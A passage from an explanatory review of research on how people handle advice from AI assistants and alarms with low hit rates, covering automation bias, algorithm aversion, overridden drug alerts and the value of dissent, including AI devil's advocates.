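The effect may be small in practice. In another of their examples, a person sorts cases into three serious categories and one routine one. The AI's advice draws attention to the routine cases and away from the differences between serious ones, but decision quality falls by only 0.6%. When every correct classification is equally valuable, advice doesn't lower quality at all under the same information costs. The model shows that this harm is possible, but not how common it is.

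### When people stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask an AI for help. The researchers chose questions that this AI almost always got wrong.

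In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results per 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
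|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, no AI | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| Unpaid, AI | 7 | 92 | 1 |
| Paid, no AI | 27 | 34 | 39 |
| Paid, AI | 14 | 79 | 7 |

The AI led unpaid participants to give 54 more wrong answers per 100 questions. About 34 of these would otherwise have been "I don't know", and the other 20 would have been right.

Payment for accuracy doubled the share of right answers among people with the AI, from 7% to 14%, and raised the share of questions they declined from 1% to 7%. The share of right answers among people without the AI stayed at 27%. In the two earlier experiments with payment, where consulting the AI was optional, people with money at stake asked for its advice somewhat less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in one of them). But payment did not bring people's results close to what they would have been without the AI. Under the payment rule, the average paid participant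 with the AI would lose about 39 cents over six questions, while declining all six would have cost nothing.

The AI also made people much more confident. In the experiment that measured this, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three experiments in which Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern among 1,372 people. Faulty AI advice on reasoning puzzles made people less accurate than they were without AI, but consulting the AI made them more confident. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

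Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't be explained as sensible use of a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants may not have known that. People in the game-show experiment described earlier expected an AI to be right about 60% of the time, and under this payment rule, anyone who thinks an AI is right more than half the time should give its answer. So the participants may have been misinformed about the AI rather than careless. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not record whether people looked for answers elsewhere, so it is unclear whether the AI's advice made people stop searching or replaced what would have been a guess.

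### Does a low hit rate keep people alert?

If good advice makes people stop thinking, worse advice might keep them alert. For an older experiment, described in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge from job applications whether candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. Each recruiter had a nearly perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was.

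| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 53% | 74% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, and followed its advice less often. This is fairly good evidence that they were more alert, but the evidence that they made better decisions is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The recruiters with the weaker AI also did better on a second measure, which took their confidence into account, but that difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

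Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that neither group of recruiters improved on its AI. The weaker AI alone was right about 75% of the time, so the recruiters' work added almost nothing, and the better AI would have beaten its recruiters by more than ten percentage points. Collins also notes that the instructions described the two AIs differently, for example saying that one had made "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", so the wording may have affected the recruiters more than the accuracy figures did.

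Even if the result is real, it is weak evidence about assistants that are usually wrong, because both AIs were right at least three-quarters of the time. It also doesn't account for the extra time that staying alert takes. The recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 19 more minutes per 100 applications to make perhaps one more correct decision.

More recent experiments suggest that people adapt to a worse AI, but slowly and incompletely. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* includes a test in which the AI got worse partway through. People's performance dropped sharply, then partly recovered. In the previous section's experiments with an always-wrong adviser, however, people did not become more careful at all without feedback.

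A low hit rate may also make people guard against false alarms more than omissions. The British mammogram readers resisted the software's false marks, yet they missed far more of the cancers that it had not marked. Frequent false alarms give people practice in rejecting suggestions, but that doesn't help when the assistant fails to make one.

### Who is most at risk

Inexperienced people are usually more vulnerable to false prompts. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, when the supposed AI rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, the average bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern in brain scans where an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. The table shows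 how often readers rated these scans as unremarkable.

| Readers' experience | Without AI | With false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Each figure is based on only 30 ratings, but the most experienced readers seem to have known enough to dismiss the false findings. Experience may protect people less well when the software fails to flag a problem. The readers in the British study were also experienced, yet their sensitivity for the cancers that the software missed fell by almost half.

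*Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, varied the quality of AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. People who were sceptical of AI were better at detecting its errors, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much.

*Stuck on Suggestions* found that the AI's answers influenced participants more under time pressure. This fits both explanations of anchoring, since a hurried person has less time to adjust away from a number or to think of reasons it might be wrong. An assistant that takes up people's time with bad suggestions could therefore make them more likely to accept the next one.

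People without a first opinion may be the most easily misled by a wrong AI suggestion. They may never realise there was anything to question, whereas someone who already has an answer will notice when the AI disagrees and can compare its reasons with their own. In the film experiments, almost everyone who would have said "I don't know" gave an answer once the AI had suggested one. A first opinion only partly protects people, though, because many who would have been right on their own also ended up wrong.

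## Why people ignore an adviser that is usually wrong

In the film experiments, people accepted an AI's wrong answers far too readily. Other people reject suggestions that would have helped them. This mistake is hard to spot when the hit rate is low, because someone who rejects every suggestion from an assistant with a 10% hit rate will be right nine times out of ten.

### Ordinary discounting

People tend to give advice too little weight even when the adviser is another person of similar ability. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) calls this egocentric discounting, and *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people typically move 30–35% of the way towards someone else's estimate, although moving halfway would usually make them more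 accurate.

One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012). That would fit the earlier finding that an AI persuaded far more people in conversation than with a one-line hint.

Discounting advice can also be sensible. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people in experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but that outside experiments, trusting too much can end very badly. When an adviser is usually wrong, people may even discount its advice too little. In the earlier repair example, the best fixed weight to give the advice was only about 11%.

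### Abandoning a better forecaster

Algorithm aversion goes further than discounting. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers, using application data such as test scores and interview quality to predict how real business students had ranked among their classmates. The model used the same data.

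Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answers. Others saw the model's forecasts with the right answers, some did both, and the rest skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model's average error was 22 percentiles, and the participants' was 27. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce their willingness to bet on themselves. The same thing happened when people chose between the model and another participant, and in a different task where human errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

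This model was usually wrong by the standard that determined the bonus. The table shows how often forecasts fell within five percentiles of the truth and how often participants thought they did.

| | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 18% | 14% |
| Estimated by people who had seen neither | 47% | 37% |
| Estimated by people who had seen both | 37% | 32% |

People who had seen both the model's results and their own still thought the model was right twice as often as it was. They also thought, correctly, that it did better than they did, but most of them bet on themselves anyway.

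One explanation, from a Chicago Booth article on Dietvorst's later work, is that people tend to ask whether an algorithm meets some target, when they should ask whether it would do better than they would. An assistant that is right one time in 10 will miss almost any target, even if its user alone would be right only one time in 20.

People seem less likely to ignore an adviser when they have some control over the result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

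### When people prefer algorithms

Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds and could revise their guess. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The average weight of advice was 0.45 in the algorithm group and 0.30 in the other group. The researchers found the same preference for algorithms in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. Other researchers, asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, expected people to prefer human advice.

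The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and the advice about the photograph was only a pound off. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who had not seen the model's forecasts also tended to choose it. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that aversion disappears as the AI's known error gets smaller.

Whether people prefer an algorithm also depends on what it is compared with. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with another adviser, whereas most of the 2015 studies compared it with the participant's own judgment, which people tend to favour over anyone's advice. When Logg and colleagues let people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for algorithms weakened. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly also gave the algorithm less weight than lay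 people did, and this made them less accurate.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found only a small average aversion to AI (−0.21 standard deviations), which varied a lot with the setting. MIT Sloan describes another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and the task didn't call for a personal approach.

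People may therefore trust a new assistant at first and then come to distrust it. If its hit rate is 10%, its first suggestion has a 90% chance of being wrong, so they may lose that initial trust quickly.

### A taste for being exactly right

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) found in nine studies with 4,820 participants that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to forecasting error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger to them than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and by 12.

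This can make an erratic adviser attractive. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes an experiment in which people chose between forecasting models with the same average performance and expected earnings. They would pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to be far off.

In another experiment, people chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. As the task became more unpredictable, the algorithm was less likely to make a perfect forecast, and people became more likely to choose their own. They did this even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect. People may therefore be most likely to reject a good assistant on problems where nobody can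 be right often.

Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, expresses the idea as a formula:

penalty = error^α

When α is 2, large errors count heavily, as they do in many statistical models. When α is 1, each extra unit of error counts the same. When α is below 1, each extra unit counts less than the one before. The table shows the penalties for three advisers, where lower is better.

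| Adviser | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always off by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact half the time, otherwise off by 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Exact 2 times in 10, off by 4 four times and by 8 four times | 32 | 4.8 | 1.93 |

Dietvorst tested the first two advisers as models people could use in place of their own predictions. Both would earn people the same amount on average, and both were better than the participants, whose practice predictions were off by an average of 1.77. Only 36% of people used the model that was always off by one, but 51% used the one that was exact half the time.

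The third adviser, which was exact two times in ten, was much less popular. When people chose between it and the adviser that was always off by one, 92% chose the one that was always off by one, although the bonus rules again made the two equally profitable. A person would prefer the third adviser only if their α were below about 0.13, which means caring about almost nothing except perfect answers.

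An occasionally brilliant assistant is more like the third adviser. Suppose α is ½ and a person's own guesses are always off by 10. An assistant that is exact half the time would have a lower average penalty than the person as long as its other answers were off by less than 40. If it were exact only one time in ten, its other answers would have to be off by less than about 12. Valuing exact answers highly is therefore unlikely to make an assistant with a low hit rate worth following unless its wrong answers are close.

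In some tasks, people judge a near miss almost as harshly as a large error. Dietvorst asked people to rate, on a nine-point scale, how happy someone would be after betting on a die roll. The average rating was 5.25 points lower for a bet that was off by one than for a correct bet, and each further unit of error lowered it by at most 0.2 points. A suggested cause for a software fault may feel more like a bet on a die than a temperature forecast. If so, people may care mainly about how often such suggestions are right.

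*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* provides some contrary evidence. It found no sign of diminishing sensitivity, and people in some areas accepted fewer errors from algorithms than from human experts. But the survey measured how many errors people would accept, not how bad a single large error feels.

Human forecasters can become famous despite a poor hit rate. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) describes an analysis of published forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, but people saw the real sages as those whose unusual predictions had been spectacularly right once or twice, even though those forecasters were usually wrong. The public may remember only the successes, whereas someone who uses an assistant every day has to deal with each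 of its failures.

### Alarms and silence

Research on alarms shows that different errors damage trust in different ways. The researcher Joachim Meyer called acting when an alarm sounds "compliance" and relaxing when it is silent "reliance" (a narrower meaning than in "over-reliance").

False alarms give people a reason to respond slowly or not at all when the alarm sounds, while an alarm that has failed to warn them of a problem gives them a reason to keep checking for themselves when it is silent.

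In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) had people fly a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching for system failures, with an automated aid to warn them of failures. People handled the failures worse when the aid was prone to false alarms. When it was prone to missing failures, they did worse at their other tasks, probably because they spent more time watching the instruments.

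Trust in a system's alarms and trust in its silence are not completely separate. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, misses mainly made people less willing to relax when the system was silent, but false alarms reduced both kinds of trust. False alarms may be so noticeable that they lower people's opinion of the whole system. However, the British mammogram readers described earlier seem to have distrusted the software's marks but not its silence.

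People who doubt an alarm often respond to some of its warnings and ignore the rest. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, about nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. The others tended to respond to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 10 of 100 alarms are true, responding to any alarm takes 3 minutes, and responding to a true one saves 100 minutes. A person who responds to every alarm gains 700 minutes. A person who matches, responding to 10 at random, on average catches one true alarm and gains 70 minutes. If each response took 15 minutes, ignoring every alarm would be best.

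*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled results from 20 studies and proposed a reliability threshold of about 70%, below which people did worse with an aid than without one. Someone who ignored a bad aid should do about as well as someone without one, so the threshold suggests that people keep depending on aids they would do better to ignore.

We can infer little about hit rates from this threshold, because reliability here generally means the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those where it correctly flags nothing. By that measure, the sepsis program described earlier was 87% reliable, even though 85.5% of its alerts were wrong. The 70% figure is also an average over very different tasks, and in many of them people had to do something else at the same time. It can't be right for every task, since the break-even point depends on how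 well people do alone and how long checking takes.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Doctors who order drugs by computer get alerts about allergies, doses and drugs that may interact. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts, depending on the study.

A high override rate doesn't show whether doctors are ignoring good advice or bad. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 alerts and found that doctors overrode 53% of them. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely between types of alert.

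| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergies | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Drugs and doses for patients with kidney problems | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although they were nearly always right to dismiss the former and nearly always wrong to dismiss the latter. They may have become used to dismissing all alerts, or the kidney alerts may have been harder to judge. A hospital that tried to reduce overrides for every type of alert would make doctors spend more time on allergy alerts that they were right to dismiss.

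### Cadets and civilians

A recent military experiment seems to show both kinds of error in the same people. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample was also 25 or under and had attended university.

Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They then usually got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The table shows results for the easier trials with AI advice, where all the identifying features were at least partly visible.

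| Share of all trials | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, participant did not switch | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Advice wrong, participant switched to it | 9.0% | 3.9% |

Kahn and colleagues call the first row algorithm aversion and the second automation bias, and conclude that aversion was much more common in both groups. But the first row seems to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so we can infer from the figures that people kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten of those trials.

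The practice rounds, in which the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%, allow a rough adjustment. If each group was as accurate in the easier trials as in practice, the public rejected a correction they needed in about 19% of trials and the cadets in about 6%. On this estimate, people still turned down good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, but by a much smaller margin. The cadets would also look better than the public on both measures, whereas Kahn and colleagues found a difference only in automation bias. The estimate is uncertain because participants had less time in the main trials than in practice.

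The second row understates how often people followed wrong advice, because it also counts trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, about 18% of the public and 8% of the cadets followed it, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still being tested. The public hardly responded to this information. Military training may explain the difference, but the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

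### Why these people held back

In the West Point experiment, people gave an answer first, and the screen reminded them of it before they made a final choice, which probably made them reluctant to switch. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, the supposed AI's rating came with the scan, and in the film experiments, many people had no answer of their own to defend.

The aircraft advice also came without an argument, like the one-line hints that people had found easy to resist. Participants could check the aircraft picture against a guide, while the film questions depended on details that most people couldn't recall.

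Distrust of machines seems to have mattered less. Neither group switched significantly more or less often for an AI than for a human analyst. People's tendency to discount advice from any source, along with cases where they already agreed, may explain most of the result.

### Justified and costly ignoring

People are right to ignore an assistant whose hit rate is below their break-even point. The programmers Clara and David shared an assistant with a hit rate of 10%, which made it worth checking for her but not for him. If both stopped looking at its suggestions, only Clara would be worse off, but an observer might call them both averse to algorithms because they behaved the same way.

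The break-even hit rate falls as good suggestions become more valuable. If a right suggestion saved Clara 1,000 minutes instead of 100, checking would save her time overall at any hit rate above 0.6%, down from 6.1%. Rejecting a correct warning can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

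Clara could easily give up on this assistant too soon, even though it is worth using. If she stops after ten wrong suggestions in a row, there is a 35% chance that she will quit after the first ten. If she waits for 20 in a row, there is still a 12% chance that she will quit after the first 20. Once she stops checking its suggestions, she will get no further evidence about its hit rate, so nothing will correct her mistake. But someone who trusts a bad assistant too much will keep running into its errors, at least when they are visible.

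One remedy is to keep checking a small random sample, much as Knuth did with the reports of errors in his books. A sample can also show whether the assistant has improved or whether one type of suggestion is better than the rest. But sampling takes patience when the hit rate is low. If one suggestion in ten is right and Clara checks one in ten, she will find a right one only about once in every hundred suggestions.

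## When a wrong suggestion still improves thinking

A wrong suggestion can lead a person to the right answer. The calculations so far leave out this benefit and, when a wrong suggestion is rejected, count only the time spent checking it. Suppose David's assistant blames a fault on the database. He finds nothing wrong there, but while looking, he notices that the program reads dates in the wrong format, which is the real cause. David loses an average of 2.2 minutes per suggestion with this assistant. If the wrong suggestions he rejects saved him an average of about three minutes each in this way, he would break even.

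Psychologists have studied this effect mainly in groups of people, where the suggestion comes from someone who disagrees with the others.

### Nemeth's theory of dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argued in 1986 that the effect of disagreement depends on how many people disagree. People who disagree with most of a group feel stress and tend to assume the majority is right. They focus on whether the majority's answer or their own is correct, and hardly consider other possibilities. When only a minority disagrees with them, people also reconsider, but they look at the question from several angles and may find an answer nobody has proposed.

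In *Creative problem solving as a result of majority vs minority influence*, Nemeth and Wachtler (1983) tested this with puzzles in which people look for a simple shape hidden in a complex drawing. People who heard a majority's answers either copied them exactly or did about as well as they would have alone. Those who heard a minority's answers found solutions that the minority had not offered, and these tended to be correct.

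An experiment by Nemeth and Kwan, described in *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information* (Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues, 1990), suggests how this happens. People saw strings of letters such as "tNOWap" and named the first three-letter word they noticed, which was always the one in capitals. They then learned that either a minority or a majority of their group had first noticed the same capitals read backwards ("won"). Next, they had to find as many words as they could in a series of letter strings. People who had heard about a minority read the letters forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and so found more words. Those who had heard about a majority found more backward words but fewer of the others, so they did no better than people who had heard no dissent.

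Dissent seems to help more when it is repeated and consistent. In the 1990 experiments, people listened to lists of words and wrote down the first category they noticed, which was nearly always fruit. Some learned after each of three lists that one person in their group of four had noticed birds first. They later recalled 60% of the words, compared with 48% for people who received no feedback. Recall did not clearly improve when people heard about the dissenter only once or when the dissenter's answers were inconsistent. An assistant that gives a different answer each time may therefore stimulate less thought than one that repeats the same answer.

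These dissenters were unusual but not wrong, since "won" is a real word and noticing birds first isn't a mistake. It is also unclear whether an AI is more like a minority or a majority. It is a single voice, but people who trust it may assume it is right, as they would with a majority. If so, the theory implies that a trusted assistant would narrow people's thinking, while one with a reputation for being wrong might widen it.

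Martin and Hewstone (1999), in *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, found evidence against one half of the theory but for the half that matters most here. Participants read a problem with one of three solutions, supported by either a majority or a minority, and then solved a second problem with a similar structure. If people adopt a majority's way of thinking, participants should have been more likely to reuse a solution that a majority supported, but they were not. When a minority supported the solution, participants were more likely to find the best answer to the second problem, even if the solution they had read was not the best one.

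### Groups in which everyone was wrong

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps when every opinion is wrong. They asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses.

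In most groups, each member saw only six of the ten facts about each candidate. The researchers chose these facts so that the best candidate seemed to have three strengths and three weaknesses, and the others four strengths and two weaknesses. In a trial run, 11% of people with such partial information preferred the best candidate. A group could identify that candidate reliably only by combining what its members knew.

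The students memorised their facts, recorded a choice and handed back their sheets. The researchers then used those choices to put the groups together.

| Members before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, nobody right | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, one member right | 42 | 62% |
| Had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement among wrong opinions helped because it made people share more of what they knew. Groups that agreed had little reason to go through the facts, and one picked its candidate without mentioning any. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% in groups that agreed. They were also less inclined to keep repeating facts that supported their own first choices.

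Some of the extra facts were about the best candidate, even when nobody had favoured that person. Once the researchers accounted for how much each group had discussed the best candidate, disagreement had no further effect on the result. It also didn't matter whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

Each additional correct decision took nearly an hour of extra discussion, or almost three hours of people's time in a group of three, assuming that groups in which nobody was right talked for as long as the other groups that disagreed.

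The difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the researchers couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985) found no benefit from conflict. Groups succeeded 12% of the time when their information favoured two rival wrong candidates, and 24% of the time when it favoured only one. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that at most 15 of the 57 groups in that experiment held the mix of opinions that Stasser and Titus had intended.

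Suppose an AI's disagreement worked as well as a fellow student's, and the AI was right 10% of the time. Groups that had agreed on a wrong candidate would succeed about 30% of the time instead of 7%, and about three-quarters of the gain would come from the AI's wrong suggestions.

This is probably too optimistic, because the students who disagreed also had facts that the others lacked, whereas an AI that has made a mistake may have nothing useful to add. Disagreement can only bring out knowledge that people already have or can get. Someone who barely remembers a film won't recall the colour of a turtle in it any better because an AI disagrees with their guess.

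### Sincere dissent and devil's advocates

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), people produced more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view. This was true whether people knew that the advocate really held the assigned view, knew that the advocate did not, or didn't know what the advocate thought. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mainly prompted people to think of reasons why their first view was right.

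Devil's advocates were less effective than sincere dissenters even when they believed what they argued, so the role itself seems to weaken an argument. An AI told to disagree is playing that role, and people who know about the instruction may defend what they already think. An ordinary wrong suggestion might help more, because the AI has offered it as a real answer.

However, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews in which devil's advocates improved group decisions, even if sincere dissenters would have improved them more. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) point out that human advocates often argue poorly for views they don't hold, and that colleagues may come to dislike them for it. An AI doesn't risk friendships by disagreeing, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that it can argue persuasively for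 a false answer. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by showing people the same AI counterargument and varying whether they believe the AI was told to disagree.

### AI devil's advocates

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a task much like the choice of pilot. In 138 groups of three, members chatted online to choose one of three job candidates, and each member's information favoured a different candidate. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt quiet members to speak, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. Its only information about the candidates came from the chat.

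All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with the AI and 32.6% of those without it. The AI did not know the answer, so it must have helped by changing the discussion. But the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the AI playing devil's advocate, because the AI also did two other jobs.

The scoring also leaves some doubt about whether the AI helped people find the best candidate. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. In some of those groups, the AI may only have helped win over a third member after the other two had found the right answer.

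An earlier and larger experiment found less benefit. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025), 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final decisions.

Power can also limit what an AI's disagreement achieves. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who wanted a different outcome. The seniors decided whether the junior would get a bonus. In some discussions, an AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages. Juniors rated their overall experience of these discussions 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.8 without the AI. Yet across the whole experiment, about 80% of decisions went the seniors'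 way. The tasks had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether any decisions improved.

In another version, juniors could send their opinions privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors felt less safe and less influential than they did without the AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The dissent was sincere, but the seniors couldn't tell that it came from a person. This fits Nemeth's view that authenticity matters, although seniors may ignore a junior's opinions anyway.

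Han and Martelaro tested an AI critic on individuals by asking 45 design students to redesign a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After drafting their ideas, a third reflected on them without help, a third followed written prompts about possible conflicts, and a third received eight objections from an AI on behalf of people the design might affect. All the students then had time to revise, though a few changed nothing.

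| Average per student | Reflection alone | Written prompts | AI critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |

One student proposed a chatbot that would answer every question online. The AI objected that older people might not use smartphones or computers, so the student changed the chatbot to record the problem and refer people to the city's call centre. Students didn't need every objection to be good. About half of the labels they gave the objections were "useful" and a quarter were "not useful".

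The AI critic led students to edit their designs more than reflection alone did, but the difference between the critic and the written prompts could easily be due to chance. A list of questions may therefore provide much of the benefit without students having to check an AI's claims. The study also doesn't show that the designs improved, because only the students themselves rated them and their ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

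### The overconfident forecaster

In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues published an experiment with an earlier generation of AI models. People made more accurate forecasts with an AI assistant's help, even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident. Arguing with a flawed assistant may have made people think harder. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey that relies on a single experiment for this point, notes that the experiment did not isolate the cause.

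The assistant's forecasts may simply have contained useful information. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the result as evidence that AI forecasts can be "informative anchors". Suppose someone thinks an event has a 40% chance of happening, the best available estimate is 75%, and an overconfident AI says 95%. Moving halfway towards the AI's forecast brings the person to 67.5%, much closer to 75%, without any new ideas.

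An overconfident forecast can still point in the right direction, so this experiment is weak evidence that wrong suggestions help. A better test would use forecasts that point the wrong way and check whether people still improve.

### When people copy the flaws

A flawed suggestion can also narrow people's thinking. People who have seen an example stay close to it and may copy its faults, which designers call fixation. Fixation is similar to anchoring, but involves features instead of numbers.

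In a 1991 experiment, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering students to design a spill-proof coffee cup. The instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces. Students who also saw an example with both features were more likely than the other students to include them in their own designs.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists fixation among the risks of relying on AI for ideas. In a 2024 experiment by Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, 60 people sketched design ideas after seeing an example. Those who used an AI image generator stayed closer to the example than people who worked without help. They also produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas.

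AI examples don't always have this effect. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked more than 800 people for creative uses of everyday objects, such as a tyre. Before answering, people saw ideas from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ideas from ChatGPT. Seeing many AI ideas made people's answers more different from one another, but no more original on average. The examples weren't deliberately flawed, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether people copy faults.

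### What makes the difference

Whether a wrong suggestion helps probably depends partly on whether people already have a view. The students choosing a pilot had each made a choice before they heard any disagreement, and the design students had a draft. In the coffee-cup experiment, however, the flawed example came first. The film experiments described earlier also fit this pattern, since people who would otherwise have said "I don't know" mostly gave the AI's wrong answer. But these experiments differ in many other ways. A direct test would give people the same flawed suggestion either before or after they had formed a view.

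People who already have a view can become fixated on it. None of the design students who reflected without help deleted an idea or replaced part of one, although they knew they could. Of the 15 students with the AI critic, 11 protected their own ideas by marking parts of their design as closed to further objections. Some protected their plans to use AI or a chatbot because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

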